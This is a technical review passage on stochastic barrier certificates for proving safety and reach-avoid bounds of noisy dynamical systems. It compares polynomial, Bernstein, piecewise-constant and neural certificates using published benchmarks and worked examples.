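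Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, use a separate polynomial for each step. The polynomials certify a lower bound on the reach-avoid probability, so they must be small on the unsafe set and large at the start. Each step i has its own slack β_i. Over H steps, the bound loses the sum of the β_i, whereas a single function would lose H times the largest one. A further allowance α_i lets each polynomial be slightly above zero on the unsafe set, because a polynomial that is zero on a whole region is zero everywhere.

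The table compares their certified lower limits with the simulated reach-avoid probabilities. Higher is better.

| System and horizon | Simulated | One polynomial | One polynomial per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracting map, 2 variables, H = 10 | 0.96 | 0.93 (degree 24, 77 s) | 0.94 (degree 16, 72 s) |
| Room temperatures, 2 variables, H = 10 | 0.85 | 0.57 (degree 12, 416 s) | 0.81 (degree 8, 453 s) |
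| Room temperatures, 3 variables, H = 10 | 0.82 | 0.05 (degree 8, 5,148 s) | 0.74 (degree 6, 5,989 s) |
| Aircraft, 3 variables, H = 10 | 0.99 | 0.00 (degree 10, 7 s) | 0.55 (degree 6, 59 s) |
| Aircraft, 3 variables, H = 30 | 0.99 | 0.70 (degree 24, 406 s) | 0.99 (degree 6, 1,124 s) |

On the three-room system, the certified failure probability falls from 0.95 to 0.26. The simulated probability is 0.18, so the looseness ratio falls from 5.3 to 1.4. The ratios for short horizons may overstate the looseness, because Mazouz and colleagues simulated the contracting map for 100 steps, and a system with more time is more likely to reach its target.

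The figures in the single-polynomial column may be too high because the finite-horizon theorem behind them lacks a condition that its proof needs when no steps remain. For a system that never moves, a function that equals 1 on the initial set and falls to 0 at the unsafe set meets all the stated conditions and gives a reach-avoid probability of 1, even though the system never reaches its target. The version with one function per step includes the condition, so its figures do not have this problem, and its true advantage is, if anything, larger than in the table.

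Mazouz and colleagues put the worst-case computation for one polynomial per step over H steps at (H + 1)³ times that for a single polynomial of the same degree, or 1,331 times for ten steps. Using lower degrees offsets much of this increase. For the aircraft, a polynomial of degree 24 in three variables has 2,925 coefficients, and one of degree 6 has 84. By the same formula, 31 polynomials of degree 6 take slightly less computation than one of degree 24, although in the experiment they took almost three times as long.

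### Gaussian noise and endless horizons

Normally distributed noise eventually carries the walker off any bounded path, so her smallest zero-slack certificate is 1 everywhere. The resulting bound is useless but tight, because the true escape probability is also 1.

This happens even to systems that are extremely safe in practice. Suppose the walker corrects half of her deviation at every step, so that x′ = 0.5x + w. Her position settles into a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 11.5 centimetres, which puts the ditch 8.7 standard deviations away. She falls in about once in 2 × 10¹⁷ steps, or more than six billion years at one step per second. An infinite-horizon certificate still cannot give a useful bound on the probability that she ever falls in.

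A target can restore an informative bound. Cao and colleagues compare several conditions for infinite-horizon reach-avoid problems, in which the system only has to stay safe until it reaches the target. One common condition combines a zero-slack safety certificate with a second function whose expected value falls by a fixed amount per step outside the target. The safety certificate requires safety for all time, so under Gaussian noise and a bounded safe set this condition certifies a probability of zero, even though the real probability can be high. For example, suppose the uncorrected walker's path has a handrail within 10 centimetres of the centre line on each side, and the walk ends when she reaches it. Starting 25 centimetres off centre, she succeeds about 80 per cent of the time.

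Cao and colleagues also restate a condition that is both necessary and sufficient, which its originators obtained by relaxing a Bellman equation, the infinite-horizon form of the recursion for V_k. It uses one function v, with these requirements:

- v is at least p on the initial set.
- v(x) ≤ E[v(x′)] for every safe state outside the target.
- v is at most 1 on the target and at most 0 outside the safe set.

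Such a function exists if and only if the reach-avoid probability is at least p from every initial state, provided that the system cannot remain safe and outside the target for ever. Without this assumption the equivalence can fail, as it does for the system that never moves. Gaussian noise on a bounded safe set ensures that the assumption holds, since every run eventually reaches the target or leaves the safe set. Any pair of functions meeting the older condition also yields a valid v, namely 1 minus the safety certificate, so the best bound from the new condition is at least as tight.

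Two conditions that are equally strong in principle can give very different results in a search. With zero slack, the single-function condition of Mazouz and colleagues is almost the same as this one if the allowance α is subtracted from the function. They compared it with an earlier reach-avoid supermartingale that corresponds to α = 0. On a system with one state variable, polynomials of degree 10 certified a probability of 0.96 with the allowance and 0.17 without it.

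### Several functions and several steps

Zero-slack certificates are exact in principle, so relaxing the infinite-horizon condition can help only by allowing simpler functions to serve as certificates. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Oumer, Murali and Zamani, 2025) develops two such relaxations and combines them.

The first relaxation, k-induction, allows the expected score to rise by up to c in a single step, provided that it does not rise over k steps taken together. The system observed at every k-th step then satisfies the supermartingale condition. Ville's inequality applies to each of the k interleaved sequences, one for each starting step. Adding their bounds gives kη + k(k − 1)c/2, so loosening the condition on each step multiplies the initial value by k.

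The second approach, which Oumer and colleagues call interpolation-inspired, uses a chain of functions B₀, B₁, …, B_ℓ. The initial bound γ applies only to B₀. The expected value of B_{i+1} after one step is at most α_i times the current value of B_i, where α_i is a chosen constant, and only the last function, B_ℓ, has to be a supermartingale. The proof adds up the probabilities of escape at each of the first ℓ steps and uses Ville's inequality to bound the probability of escape at any later step.

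Oumer and colleagues use the example x′ = 0.5x + 0.05w, where w is standard normal. The state space runs from 0 to 3, the initial set from 2 to 2.3 and the unsafe set from 1.6 to 1.9. They adopt the convention that the process stops for good when it leaves the state space. Without it, the noise would eventually carry the state into the unsafe set, so the true escape probability would be 1.

| Certificate | Certified safety | Certified bound on escape |
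|---|---|---|
| One polynomial, degree 3 | 0.006 | 0.994 |
| One polynomial, degree 6 | 0.108 | 0.892 |
| One polynomial, degree 10 | 0.389 | 0.611 |
| Chain of two cubics | 0.141 | 0.859 |
| Chain of three cubics | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Chain of three cubics, k = 2 | 0.395 | 0.605 |
| Chain of four cubics, k = 3 | 0.495 | 0.505 |

Four cubics therefore do better than one polynomial of degree 10, but the true escape probability is far smaller than any of these bounds. From the most dangerous start, 2.3, the next state averages 1.15, which is nine standard deviations below the lower edge of the unsafe set. The chance of landing in the unsafe set is about 10⁻¹⁹, and later steps carry the state further away. Oumer and colleagues attribute the weak guarantee to reachable states that lie very close to the unsafe set. The initial set is only 0.1 away from it, but a typical run jumps over the unsafe set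 in its first step. A certificate has to be low on the initial set, at least 1 on the unsafe set and low again just below it, which is a hard shape for a low-degree polynomial to fit. The slack is zero here, so the inequality does not cause the looseness.

Part of the loss comes from the formula. The sum over the first steps includes γ for an escape at step zero, which cannot happen because the initial and unsafe sets do not overlap. Dropping that term lowers the last row's bound from 0.505 to 0.163 with the same four functions.

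On larger systems, a chain of polynomials can give a useful bound where the search for a standard certificate fails. For a predator–prey model with two state variables, Oumer and colleagues found no standard certificate up to degree 8, which must mean no useful one, since the constant function 1 is always a certificate. A chain of two polynomials of degree 5 certified a safety probability of at least 0.856 in 14 seconds. For a system with four state variables, the standard search again failed up to degree 8. A chain of three polynomials of degree 6 certified 0.9997 in 207 seconds, and a combination with k = 2 reached the same figure at degree 5 in 1,739 seconds. They report no simulated or model-checked value for either system, so the looseness ratios are unknown.

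### Limits from below

Reversing the inequalities gives a lower bound on the escape probability instead of an upper one. If L_k is at most 1 on the unsafe set, L₀ is at most 0 on the safe set, and L_k(x) is at most E[L_{k−1}(x′)] for every safe x, then the same induction shows that L_k(x) never exceeds the true probability V_k(x).

Let L_k(x) be the probability that a walker who ignores the ditch is beyond the right-hand edge after exactly k steps. L satisfies all three conditions, and for ten steps from 25 centimetres off centre it equals 0.0089. The clipped quadratic's bound of 0.151 is therefore at most 17 times too high, and we can establish this without a grid or a simulation.

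*Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (Xue, Ong and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions of this kind with a single function for all steps, building on the dynamic programming framework of Chen and colleagues. An earlier condition needed a function with a finite maximum over every state the system can reach in one step. Under Gaussian noise, those are all the states, and only constant polynomials have both a finite maximum and a finite minimum over an unbounded space. Xue and colleagues show that a constant gives an upper limit of 1 or more on the safety probability, which is uninformative. Their refined condition drops the requirement, so a convex solver can search over ordinary polynomials for a lower limit on the escape probability. Dividing a certified bound by this lower limit gives a proven maximum for the bound's looseness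 ratio.

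## Polynomial and piecewise-constant certificates

For the walker on the footpath, no certificate with a constant slack can bring the bound much below 0.13, and the best published polynomial gives a bound of 0.1614. The difference depends on which functions the search can choose from and how the solver checks them. Most published software searches either polynomials or functions that are constant on each cell of a grid.

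### The sum-of-squares search

The search fixes the degree of the polynomial B and solves for its coefficients, the initial value η and the slack β. Each of the four conditions requires a polynomial to be non-negative on some set: B on all states, B − 1 on the unsafe set, η − B on the initial set, and B(x) + β − E[B(x′)] on the safe set. The last expression is a polynomial in x whenever the system's function f is a polynomial, because averaging over the noise replaces powers of w with known constants. For the walker, E[(x + w)⁴] = x⁴ + 0.06x² + 0.0003.

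Deciding whether a polynomial is non-negative is hard in general. The search therefore requires the polynomial to be a sum of squares of other polynomials, which is a stronger condition but easier to check. A polynomial p is a sum of squares exactly when p(x) = zᵀQz for some symmetric matrix Q with no negative eigenvalues, where z(x) lists all monomials up to half the degree of p, such as 1, x and x² for degree 4. Matching coefficients gives linear equations. Minimising η + Hβ subject to these equations and the condition on Q is a semidefinite programme, a type of convex problem for which good solvers exist.

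A sum of squares is non-negative everywhere, but three of the conditions each require a polynomial p to be non-negative only on part of the state space, the set where h(x) ≥ 0. The search therefore looks for a second sum of squares λ, called a multiplier, such that p − λh is also a sum of squares. Then p ≥ λh everywhere, so p is non-negative on the set but can be negative outside it.

The function B(x) = x² is an example for the walker. The unsafe set is where x² − 1 ≥ 0, and with the multiplier 1 the expression in the second condition becomes (x² − 1) − (x² − 1) = 0. The initial set is where 0.0625 − x² ≥ 0, and with η = 0.0625 and the multiplier 1 the expression in the third condition is also zero. The fourth condition needs no multiplier, and its expression is zero when β = 0.01. Zero is a sum of squares, so a search at degree 2 with constant multipliers can reach the bound of 0.1625.

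### Where polynomials lose tightness

A higher degree does not help the walker at first. Because the path is symmetric, the search can restrict itself to B(x) = ax⁴ + bx² + c at degree 4. The coefficient a cannot be negative, or B would be negative far from the path, and c cannot be negative because it is B(0). The slack must cover the expected rise at the edge of the path, which is 0.0603a + 0.01b. Adding ten times this to B(0.25) and using the requirement that a + b + c is at least 1 gives

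η + 10β ≥ 0.1625 + 0.444a + 0.8375c.

So no quartic gives a tighter bound than x². The function that gives 0.151 is zero in the middle of the path and rises only near the edges, and a polynomial needs many terms to approximate that shape. The published search first improved on x² at degree 8, and only to 0.1621.

Polynomials also keep growing on the unsafe set, where a value of 1 would do. Noise can carry the system from safe states near the edge into the unsafe set, so the excess raises the expected next score at those safe states. With B(x) = x⁸, a walker at the edge has an expected next score of 1.301, which requires a slack of 0.301. Capping the function at 1 would reduce the required slack to about 0.085. Capping a certificate at 1 never does harm, because the expected capped score is at most 1 and also at most B(x) + β, so the fourth condition still holds. But a capped polynomial is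 no longer a polynomial, so the search cannot find it. In *Piecewise Stochastic Barrier Functions*, Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024) plot a sum-of-squares certificate for a pendulum model, with values far above 1 near the boundary of the safe set.

The degree of the multipliers matters as much as the degree of B. To prove that x is non-negative between 0 and 1, take h = x(1 − x) and the multiplier 1, which leaves x − x(1 − x) = x². No constant multiplier works for x³, so a search limited to constants would reject it even though it is non-negative on the interval. A positive constant makes the remainder negative just above zero, and the constant zero leaves x³ itself, which is negative to the left of zero. The multiplier x² works and leaves x⁴.

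Amorese and Lahijanian (2025), in *On Polynomial Stochastic Barrier Functions*, measured this effect on a system with two state variables, each of which halves at every step and then receives normally distributed noise with standard deviation 0.1. With B of degree 12, raising the multipliers from degree 4 to degree 16 lowered the certified escape probability from 0.048 to 0.003. They then added two small square obstacles inside the safe set. With multipliers of degree 12, raising B from degree 16 to degree 28 left the bound at 0.70. With multipliers of degree 24, the same increase lowered it from 0.697 to 0.588.

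Non-polynomial dynamics loosen the bound further. The usual approach is to divide the safe set into pieces and enclose f on each piece between two affine functions. The search then treats the next state before noise as a new variable y and requires E[B(y + w)] ≤ B(x) + β for every y between those functions. This doubles the number of variables in the constraint, and the resulting bound is for the worst system that fits between the functions. Using more pieces narrows the gap between the functions but adds one constraint per piece.

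The last sources of looseness are numerical. For six state variables, the matrix Q for B alone has 210 rows at degree 8 and 924 at degree 12. On a machine with 128 gigabytes of memory, Mazouz and colleagues needed 8,629 seconds for a six-variable quadrotor at degree 8 and ran out of memory at degree 12. Solvers also satisfy constraints only to within a tolerance. Amorese and Lahijanian saw numerical instability in their sum-of-squares results once the multipliers reached degree 28. They note that an absolutely correct certificate would need a rigorous check of the solver's accuracy.

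### Bernstein polynomials

Amorese and Lahijanian tested a way to avoid semidefinite programming. On the interval from 0 to 1, any polynomial of degree n is a combination of the Bernstein polynomials, which are xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ times a binomial coefficient, for k from 0 to n. These are non-negative and add up to 1, so the polynomial's value at any point is a weighted average of its Bernstein coefficients and can't be less than the smallest of them. The Bernstein coefficients depend linearly on the coefficients of B, so the search for B becomes a linear programme.

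The smallest Bernstein coefficient can be a loose lower bound on a polynomial. On [0, 1], x² − x + 0.3 has a minimum of 0.05, but its degree-2 Bernstein coefficients are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.3, which don't prove that it is nonnegative. Rewriting it at degree 5 raises the smallest coefficient to 0. Halving the interval and keeping degree 2 gives a lower bound of 0.05 on each half, which is exact. In theory, both refinements converge faster than raising the degree of sum-of-squares multipliers.

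In the experiments, the sum-of-squares search won. The table gives the lowest certified escape probability that each method reached within 8 gigabytes of memory.

| Problem | Bernstein | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 2 variables, no obstacles | 0.003 (68 s) | 0.002 (1.9 s) |
| 2 variables, two obstacles | 0.824 (101 s) | 0.588 (14.5 s) |
| 3 variables, no obstacles | 0.268 (18 s) | 0.003 (37 s) |
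| 3 variables, two obstacles | 1 (13 s) | 0.702 (91 s) |

The linear programmes became too large before the faster convergence could help. Amorese and Lahijanian attribute this to the number of constraints, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. The two-variable problem with obstacles needed 161,000 constraints for its best Bernstein result, and the next refinement ran out of memory.

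### StochasticBarrier.jl and its rivals

The toolbox *StochasticBarrier.jl* implements the sum-of-squares search and methods for piecewise-constant certificates. Mazouz and colleagues ran over 30 case studies with it, on systems with one to six state variables and a horizon of ten steps. They compared its sum-of-squares search with two earlier tools, StochasticBarrierFunctions (MATLAB) and PRoTECT (Python). All three used the same commercial solver, Mosek. PRoTECT's results vary from run to run, so they averaged ten runs.

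The most detailed comparison uses a system of two variables that shrink by 5 per cent per step and receive noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The safe set runs from −1 to 2 in each variable, and the system starts within 0.05 of zero. The certified bounds below are η + 10β, computed from the published η and β.

| Degree | PRoTECT | StochasticBarrier.jl |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.197 (0.7 s) | 0.197 (0.01 s) |
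| 4 | 0.061 (1.5 s) | 0.061 (0.02 s) |
| 8 | 0.019 (13 s) | 0.019 (0.05 s) |
| 12 | 0.014 (77 s) | 0.014 (0.2 s) |
| 24 | 0.000009 (2,998 s) | 0.013 (19 s) |
| 30 | 0.0000005 (9,888 s) | 0.013 (107 s) |

StochasticBarrierFunctions returned the trivial bound of 1 at degrees up to 12 and then ran out of memory. On the six-variable quadrotor, the new toolbox certified a bound of about 0.00001 at degree 6 in 164 seconds, while PRoTECT failed at degree 2 after more than two and a half hours.

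These experiments compare the tools with one another, not with true escape probabilities. For the shrinking system, the true value can be bounded by hand. After ten steps from −0.05, each variable is normally distributed with a mean of −0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.257, so it lies below −1 with a probability of about 0.00008. With two variables, the escape probability is at least 0.00016. Summing the corresponding tail probabilities over all ten steps gives an upper limit of 0.00035. The toolbox's bound of 0.013 is therefore between 37 and 83 times too high, and it has hardly changed since degree 12. The slack accounts for 0.012 of the bound, which is consistent with the constant slack being the main cause here too.

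The same calculation shows that PRoTECT's figures at degrees 24 and 30 must be wrong, because they are below the true probability. The two tools agree up to degree 8, so they were evidently solving the same problem, and the most likely cause is numerical error at high degree. The published safety probability of 0.99 in those rows is also inconsistent with the published η and β.

Two of the toolbox's results conflict with its description of the systems. The first is for a Van der Pol oscillator with a safe set from −6 to 6 in each variable and an initial set from −5 to 5. From the corner (5, 5), the published equations send the second variable to 5 + 0.1 × (−5 − 24 × 5) = −7.5 in one step, with noise of only 0.02. The escape probability is therefore practically 1, but the table gives a certified bound of about 0.0000002 at degree 12. The second is for a model of three unheated rooms that start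 at 21 degrees, with 10 degrees outside. After ten steps they cool to about 17.3 degrees, and each room has roughly a one in ten chance of being below the lower limit of 17. The certified bound is below 0.00002 at every degree tried. The code may have used different sets from those in the appendix, since PRoTECT also certified the oscillator as safe at degree 12. Either way, comparing tools could not reveal the discrepancy.

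Solver tolerance also affects the toolbox's results. For a model of two connected water tanks, the bound rises from 10⁻⁸ at degree 12 to 9 × 10⁻⁷ at degree 14. Polynomials of degree 14 include all those of degree 12, so the bound could not have risen with an exact solver.

### One constant per cell

A piecewise-constant certificate equals bᵢ on cell i of a grid over the safe set and 1 everywhere outside it. It therefore cannot exceed 1 on the unsafe set, and it can jump from nearly 0 to 1 at the edge of an obstacle. Its expected next value from a point in cell i is the sum of the constants, each weighted by the probability of landing in its cell, plus the probability of escape. Computing this does not require substituting the dynamics f into a polynomial, so f can be any function for which one can bound these probabilities.

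The bounds are the intervals of an interval Markov chain. The fourth condition must hold for every distribution the intervals allow, so the search minimises η + Hβ over the constants while assuming the worst distribution for each cell. Mazouz and colleagues show that this minimax problem gives the best piecewise-constant certificate for the given grid and intervals.

The path of three flagstones, with a ditch beyond the left stone and a gate beyond the right one, can be solved by hand. A walker on the middle stone falls into the ditch within two steps with probability ¼. The transition probabilities are known exactly, so the grid adds no error. One optimal choice of constants is ⅓ on the left stone and 0 on the other two, with a slack of 1/6 per step. The expected next value is ½ = ⅓ + 1/6 from the left stone and 1/6 = 0 + 1/6 from the middle stone. The bound over two steps is 0 + 2 × 1/6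 = ⅓.

No other constants give a tighter bound. A walker who goes home as soon as she reaches the right-hand stone takes two steps on average and ends in the ditch with probability ⅓, and every certificate with constant slack must also bound her probability of ending in the ditch. The excess of ⅓ over ¼ is due entirely to the constant slack.

### Three ways to find the constants

The minimax problem multiplies unknown constants by unknown probabilities, which ordinary linear programming does not allow. Mazouz and colleagues give three ways round this.

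The first uses linear programming duality. For cell i, the worst expected next value is the maximum of a linear function over the allowed distributions. This maximum equals the minimum of a second linear problem in new variables λᵢ. It is therefore at most bᵢ + β exactly when some feasible λᵢ gives the second problem a value of at most bᵢ + β, so one linear programme can search for the constants and all the λᵢ together. With K cells, the programme has about 2K² variables and K² constraints, and its worst-case running time grows as K⁶. The measured growth was milder. On the two-variable system that halves at each step, the programme took 165 seconds for 225 cells and 2,898 seconds for 2,500. With obstacles and 11,818 cells, it did not finish within 45,000 seconds.

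The second method alternates between two smaller problems. It starts with one allowed distribution per cell and finds the best constants for those. It then computes the worst distribution for each cell given these constants, using the same greedy filling procedure as interval value iteration. If any of these distributions violate the condition, the method adds them to its list and solves again. Each set of allowed distributions has finitely many corners, so the loop ends at the exact optimum. The method took 88 seconds on the 2,500 cells, but its memory use grows as distributions are added to the list.

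Gradient descent does not need the list. It treats η + Hβ as a convex function of the constants and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce it, keeping them between 0 and 1. The certificate is valid whenever the method stops, because η and β are recomputed from the final constants, but the method may stop before reaching the minimum. On the halving system with 64 cells, the exact methods certified an escape probability of at most 0.008, and gradient descent certified at most 0.048. With 2,500 cells, the bounds were 0.001 and 0.002.

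### Fine cells as a diagnostic

Mazouz and colleagues prove that, as the cells of a uniform grid shrink, the best piecewise-constant bound becomes at least as tight as the bound from any continuous certificate under the same condition. The proof uses the facts that piecewise-constant functions can approximate any continuous function on the safe set and that 1 is the best possible value outside it. The result also requires the probability intervals to shrink to single values, as the walker's do.

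If the piecewise-constant bound stops improving as the cells shrink, the remaining gap to the true probability comes from the constant slack, and a better polynomial or a larger neural network cannot close it. If a polynomial bound lies above the limit for fine cells, the excess comes from its shape, its multipliers or its solver.

The constant slack loosens the bound much more for some systems than for others. One can estimate the effect by using V_H, the probability of escaping within H steps, as the certificate. Its expected value one step later is V_{H+1}, so its slack is the largest probability, from any safe start, that the first escape happens at step H + 1. For the halving system, the starting point hardly matters after ten steps, and this probability is about 0.00002. The slack therefore adds about 0.0002 to the bound over ten steps. The true escape probability without obstacles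 is also about 0.0002, by the same sum of tail probabilities as before, so the constant slack loosens the bound by at most a factor of two. For the walker, whose starting point continues to matter, it loosens the bound by a factor of 11.

The next table shows Mazouz and colleagues' best ten-step results as certified escape probabilities. The neural certificates are networks with two hidden layers. The first two reference values are hand calculations from the published description of the system.

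| System | Reference value | Piecewise-constant | Sum of squares | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving system, 2 variables | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.024 |
| Same, with two obstacles | 0.008 | 0.062 | 0.925 | 0.064 |
| Unicycle robot, 4 variables | none | 0.002 | 1 | not run |
| Quadrotor, 6 variables | none | 0.088 | 0.100 | not run |
| Same, with two obstacles | none | 0.100 | 1 | not run |
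| Quadrotor, 8 variables | 0.05 (simulated) | 0.44 | 1 | not run |

On the halving system without obstacles, the looseness ratio is about 5 for the piecewise-constant certificate, 36 for the polynomial and over 100 for the network. The printed safety of 0.999 is rounded, so the first ratio could be anywhere from about 2.5 to 7.5. On the same sets, Amorese and Lahijanian certified an escape probability bound of 0.003 with a degree-12 polynomial and well-chosen multipliers, against 0.008 here with degree 36. They do not state their horizon, but if it was also ten steps, a polynomial can achieve a lower ratio than 36. *StochasticBarrier.jl* sets its multipliers to degree 2 by default, so users who raise only the degree of B may see little benefit.

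The row with obstacles is harder to explain. From the worst corner of the initial set, the first step lands on the nearer obstacle with a probability of about 0.0073, and all other ways to escape add less than 0.0005. The V_H certificate shows that the condition allows a bound of 0.008. Yet the piecewise-constant bound was 0.062 even with 24,336 cells, whose average width is less than a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. The constant slack cannot explain this factor of eight, and cells this small should not loosen the bound nearly so much. The network's bound stalls at almost the same value, 0.064, so the obstacles in the experiment may have been larger than those in the text.

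For the eight-variable quadrotor, the bound is about nine times the simulated probability. The bound was still falling at the last refinement, from 0.50 with 65,536 cells (four per axis) to 0.44 with 128,000, so the diagnostic does not yet apply. Of the three methods, only gradient descent finished, and it took nearly eleven hours on the larger grid. For the unicycle, calculating the probability intervals alone took over half an hour with 2,400 cells. Mazouz and colleagues plot 100,000 simulated runs for the unicycle and for the six-variable quadrotor, but do not report how many escaped.

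Polynomial certificates give tighter bounds on some coarse grids. In the toolbox experiments of Mazouz and colleagues with the pendulum, which used a different initial set, a polynomial of degree 2 certified an escape probability of at most 0.07 with 120 pieces, against 0.12 for the piecewise-constant certificate. With 480 pieces, the polynomial's bound was 0.06 and the piecewise-constant bound was 0.03. Using more pieces tightened the enclosure of the dynamics for both certificates, but only the piecewise-constant one also gained free parameters.

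A piecewise-constant certificate never gives a tighter bound than the interval Markov chain built on the same cells. The induction that proves the certified bound also applies to each round of value iteration on the chain, so the chain's upper bound after H rounds is at most bᵢ + Hβ in every cell i. For the walker, a chain with 100 cells gives an upper bound of 0.025, while no certificate with constant slack can give one below about 0.13.

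In *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) use the linear programme for the constants to choose a control input for each cell as well. They tested the method over 50 steps on a two-variable system that drifts away from the centre without control. The certified bound on the escape probability was 0.30 with 81 cells and 0.02 with both 100 and 400. None of 500 simulated runs escaped, which supports an escape probability of at most 0.006, so the 0.02 bound is probably at least three times too high.

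With an obstacle in the safe set, the certified bound was 0.04, and 6 of the 500 runs escaped. The bound is about 3.4 times the observed escape rate, but six escapes are compatible with any escape probability between about 0.004 and 0.026, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.6 to 9. The runs started at random points of the initial set, so the ratio for the worst starting point is probably somewhat lower.

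## Neural certificates

Given enough neurons, a neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, so a neural certificate can take shapes that a low-degree polynomial or a coarse grid cannot. Proving that a network meets the conditions of a certificate is much harder. No convex solver can search over networks for the best bound, so the usual procedure is to train a candidate and then check it. The check makes the bound looser, and training often stops once the bound reaches a preset probability.

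### Training, checking and training again

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's values and applies a function to each sum, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce a number called the loss. For a certificate, the loss is the sum of the violations of the certificate's conditions at sampled states.

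Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, alternate between two programs, a learner and a verifier:

1. The learner samples states from the initial set, the unsafe set and the rest of the state space, and trains the network on them. It estimates the expected next value at each state by averaging over sampled noise.
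2. The verifier covers the whole state space with cells and tries to prove the conditions for every point of each cell.
3. If some cells fail, the verifier tests whether any of them contains a definite violation. If none does, it splits the failing cells into smaller ones and tries again.
4. If it finds a definite violation, it returns all the failing cells as counterexamples. The learner adds them to its samples and resumes training.

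The loop ends when every cell passes. Only this last check is a proof, because a network can meet the conditions at every sampled state and violate them in between. The proof covers only the model whose equations the verifier uses. For this reason, *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring the deployed system for evidence that the score rises more than it should.

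Badings and colleagues study systems whose controller, or policy, is itself a neural network. The learner adjusts the policy along with the certificate, so the certified bound applies to the adjusted policy, which may be safer than the original.

### The expected next value

The average of a network's output over random noise has no simple formula, so the verifier replaces it with an upper bound. Badings and colleagues divide the set of possible noise values into cells, bound the certificate's largest value on each cell, multiply that bound by the cell's probability, and add up the products.

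The certificate x² for the walker on the flat footpath shows how large this effect can be. Its exact slack is 0.01 per step. If the verifier cuts the walker's noise into cells 10 centimetres wide, which is one standard deviation, it in effect rounds every step outwards for a walker at the right-hand edge, by 5 centimetres on average. The slack it can prove is then 0.113, more than eleven times the exact value.

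A remedy that takes less computation than finer cells is to bound the certificate on each cell by a sloping line instead of a constant, as *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti, 2022) does. The average of a line over a noise cell depends only on the cell's probability and its mean noise, which both have exact formulas when the noise is normally distributed. For x², the line through the two ends of a 10-centimetre cell is too high by only 0.0017 on average.

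| Bound on the expected next value | Slack per step | Certified bound, ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.0100 | 0.163 |
| Largest value, cells of 10 cm | 0.113 | above 1 |
| Largest value, cells of 1 cm | 0.020 | 0.263 |
| Largest value, cells of 1 mm | 0.011 | 0.173 |
| Sloping line, cells of 10 cm | 0.0117 | 0.179 |

These figures leave out the two outermost noise cells, which are unbounded, so x² has no maximum on them. Mathiesen and colleagues avoid that problem by stopping the process when it leaves a bounded state space and setting the certificate to zero outside.

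### The Lipschitz margin

The verifier also has to extend its check from finitely many states to all of them. Badings and colleagues compute the certificate's expected next value at the centre of each cell, then use Lipschitz constants to bound how much that value can differ elsewhere in the cell. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most it can change per unit of distance. If the state moves by at most τ within the cell, the policy's output moves by at most τL_π, where L_π is the policy's Lipschitz constant. The next state then moves by at most τL_f(L_π + 1), where L_f is the constant of the dynamics. The certificate's value at the next state therefore changes by at most τK, where K = L_V L_f(L_π + 1) and L_V is the certificate's constant. The expected next value at the centre must be more than τK below the certificate's lowest value in the cell.

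This margin can be entirely unnecessary. For the walker, the expected rise of x² is 0.01 at every position, so checking one position would be enough. But the method treats the next value and the present value separately, and each can change by up to 2τ on the path, so the provable slack becomes 0.01 + 4τ. Keeping the added 4τ within a tenth of the original 0.01 requires cells no more than half a millimetre wide, or 4,000 cells for a two-metre path.

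Nobody can efficiently compute the smallest Lipschitz constant of a large network, so verifiers use upper bounds. The simplest bound multiplies the constants of the layers, as though the worst inputs for all the layers always occurred together. Badings and colleagues tighten it by weighting each neuron according to its influence on later layers, and by using the fact that ReLU is half the identity function plus half the absolute value. On their example network with two inputs and two hidden neurons, the simple product gives 10, either refinement alone gives 6, and the two together give 4. One can check by hand that 4 is the exact constant. On networks of realistic size, their method took 0.2 seconds. LipBaB, a solver that can find exact constants given time, started with a bound 40 per cent higher and usually needed more than 100 seconds to improve on theirs.

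### From one to a million

Badings and colleagues certify a reach-avoid probability with no time limit. Their starting point is a function V, called a reach-avoid supermartingale, that meets these conditions for a chosen number λ:

- V is positive everywhere and at most 1 on the initial set.
- V is at least λ on the unsafe set.
- At every state outside the target where V is below λ, its expected value falls by at least some fixed ε > 0 per step.

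Dividing V by λ gives a certificate with zero slack and initial value 1/λ, so the system enters the unsafe set with probability at most 1/λ. A positive function can't keep falling by ε forever, so runs that avoid the unsafe set reach the target, and the certified reach-avoid probability is 1 − 1/λ. A guarantee of 0.999999 requires λ = 1,000,000, so V must rise from 1 to a million between the initial set and the unsafe set. If these sets are a distance D apart, V's Lipschitz constant is at least (λ − 1)/D.

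On the sloping path, each step goes towards the ditch with probability 0.3 and away from it with probability 0.7. Suppose the walker can stand anywhere, not only on the stones, and starts 20 stones from the ditch, with a bench 30 stones from the ditch as the target. The function V(x) = 2^(20 − x), where x is her distance from the ditch in stones, equals 1 at the start and 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, at the ditch. Its expected value after one step is 0.3 × 2V + 0.7 × ½V = 0.95V, so it falls by 5 per cent on average. V is the earlier certificate (½)ˣ multiplied by 2²⁰, so it again certifies a failure probability of at most about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, against a true value of 4.4 × 10⁻⁸.

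At the start, the expected fall in V is 0.05. But the Lipschitz constant is set at the edge of the ditch, where V is steepest and changes by 727,000 per stone. Keeping the margin below 0.05 therefore requires about 7 million cells per stone. Even if the verifier uses narrow cells only where necessary, it needs about 10 million cells between the ditch and the start.

The natural logarithm of V rises linearly from 0 to 13.9, or 0.69 per stone (it rises to 13.8 if λ is exactly one million). A change of at most τK in the logarithm multiplies V by at most e^(τK), so the margin becomes a percentage of V instead of a fixed amount. An expected fall of 5 per cent allows cells 0.074 of a stone wide, or about 14 per stone and 270 between the ditch and the start.

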